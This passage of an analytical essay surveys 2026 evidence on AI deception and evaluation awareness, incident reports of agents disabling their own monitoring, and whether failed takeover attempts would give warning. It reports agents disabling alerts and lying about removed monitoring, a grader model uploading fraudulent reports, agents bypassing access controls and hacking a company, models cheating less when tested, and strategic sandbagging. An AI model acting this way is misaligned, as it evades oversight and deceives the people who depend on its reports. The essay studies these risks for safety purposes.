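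Anthropic examines transcripts of its automated behaviour tests with tools that read a model's internal activity, and scores how much the model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The scenarios are artificial, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. cheema also complains that Anthropic hardly explains how the awareness changes behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or just mention its suspicion and carry on.

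In a small experiment, a newer model reduced its cheating far more than its predecessor did when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, sometimes with an added line stating that the task was part of a test of their behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. This evidence is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice softened the original title after a reader's comment. A model that hid its behaviour perfectly would have stopped cheating altogether when told about the test, and Fable 5.2 did not.

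The same experiments turned up a more direct kind of deception. Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences materially changed what the code did. The descriptions were convincing enough that when peralice first skimmed the results, the automatic graders seemed to have made a mistake. A closer reading of the code showed that the descriptions were false.

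Companies' own tests suggest that AI models can be quite skilled at hiding their operations, at least over a single task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's safety tests, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The model is also unusually good at controlling what appears in the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

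The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes, or might change suddenly as models grow. The September results do not refute the claim, since completing a hidden task in a test is much less demanding than running a hidden organisation. But as models get better at acting covertly, the case for safety has to rely more on their not being inclined to do so.

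Evidence on misleading particular people is harder to interpret. Anthropic also tests whether models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training scored in the range that the company associates with greater concern about manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that a similar version of Opus 5.5 was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 but more capable than Opus 5. Simulated targets may be much easier to fool than real people, who can check with each other or ask a friend.

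### How often they do it, and how long they keep it up

Anthropic found no long-horizon strategic deception when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. It did find rare cases of the model working around safety measures, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. These and some related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 cases in a million responses, so a rare tendency can still cause incidents regularly.

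The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This is deception on someone else's behalf, and it suggests that an AI's honesty may depend heavily on who is giving the instructions.

Tests can bring out worse behaviour than ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off, the model went beyond the permitted exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This is strong evidence that the model did not reliably stay within limits, but weaker evidence of deception, since a system can break rules without hiding it. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment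 from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the November model.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out something important. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers who examined the model's internal activity while it was breaking rules regularly found signs associated with concealment and strategic manipulation, even when its written reasoning mentioned neither. They found no coherent misaligned goals. Such signs are hard to interpret, because a person can think about hiding something without having a secret plan, and the same may be true of a model.

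OpenAI's disclosures in October 2026 give the most detail about deception outside planned tests. On 3 October, an agent doing a repair disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to disable them. In another incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

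The false denial is most relevant to takeover, because hiding an operation might require many such denials. But this one concerned a single change that someone could check. An agent keeping the change secret for months would have to give everyone who asked the same account and make the records match.

By mid-October, Forlini reports, OpenAI had published 19 incidents, the earliest from January. In one, a model that the company used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. In another, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although it had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The model that used the cryptocurrency wallet also questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

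In these last two cases the models either were bad at hiding their actions or were not trying to, since they wrote down their doubts in reasoning that OpenAI could read. But the incidents are a biased sample, because a successful deception would not be on the list. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four incidents it added in mid-October until August or later, although all four happened in June. These delays are evidence that nobody was checking closely enough, and they make it hard to judge how well the models could have hidden their actions from someone who was.

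Training may be making the tendency worse. Forlini cites an essay in which Bengio argues that OpenAI's training probably rewarded successful cheating. If a scoring program does not detect that a model cheated, it rewards the model anyway, and similar cheating becomes more likely. This process would reward undetected cheating more than detected cheating, so a model could learn to avoid detection without ever planning to take over.

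The evidence so far is consistent with models that can hide things well within a single task and sometimes mislead people about what they have done. There is no public evidence of a model misleading people about its aims for months while it prepared something. That absence is reassuring only to the extent that people could have detected such an effort, and detection gets harder as models get better at covert work.

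### When failed attempts would give a warning

If deception is among the last abilities to arrive, some AI systems will be able to do much of what a takeover requires before they can hide it. In the original invented dates, AI could break into computer systems and turn access into control by month 24, but could not conceal this until month 30. Any takeover attempt by the cyber route during those six months should fail and be noticed.

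But there might not be any takeover attempts. Under Shulman's model of a rational AI, a system that knows it will be caught has little reason to try unless it expects to lose more by waiting. Visible failures would come mostly from systems that misjudged their chances or were about to be replaced. Six months without a visible attempt would therefore be weak evidence that no system wanted control.

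A system that can deceive early can wait while its other abilities develop. In the example, concealment was ready in month 10 and the first route opened in month 20, so a system could behave well for ten months while its persuasion improved. Even frequent tests of its behaviour might reveal nothing during that time. Tests of what it could do would be more useful, unless it deliberately did badly on them.

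The incidents of 2026 look more like the world in which deception arrives late. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack on 20 July, and the attack became public on 21 July. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes the company calling the incident a "warning shot" and describing agents that worked around technical controls and collaborated through unapproved channels. However, the incidents were mostly attempts to complete a task rather than failed takeovers, and a model that cuts corners on a task might not have the goal of gaining power over people.

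Behaviour that undermines human control can be a useful warning, because some of the same abilities would help with a takeover. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such behaviour as both an early warning of loss of control and a major practical problem for safety testing.

Warnings help only if people act on them, and sometimes they do. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with taking a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. He also quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying "I think it is a good time to slow down" and describing a shift of computing power towards alignment research and monitoring. Karnofsky is less hopeful. He expects the world to keep using AI despite scattered earlier incidents, and he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people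 can very quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success.

The response can also make later warnings harder to see. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times a month and people notice 80 of these incidents. If developers then train away 90% of the behaviour that people noticed and none of the rest, 28 incidents remain, of which people see only 8. Visible incidents have fallen by 90%, but the total has fallen by only 72%. The fall in cheating that peralice observed when Fable 5.2 knew about the test could be an early case of this, though the model also cheated less than its predecessor when it was not told.

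Failed attempts are even less likely to give warning on routes that need no deception. If people hand over power willingly, there may be no failed attempt to notice. The signs would include how many decisions AI systems make without review, and whether an office could still do its work if it switched them off. People can measure both, but neither looks like an attack, and a company might report a rise in unreviewed decisions as a success.

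In an open contest of the kind Karnofsky describes, the warning signs would instead be the number of AI copies and who controls the chips they run on. These are easier to measure than an AI's aims, as long as governments know where the chips are. A very fast attack might give no sign of its own until it began, so people would have to rely on tests of how quickly models can work. When nobody is looking, as on the German wiki, a public warning can go unnoticed for weeks until someone finds it by chance.
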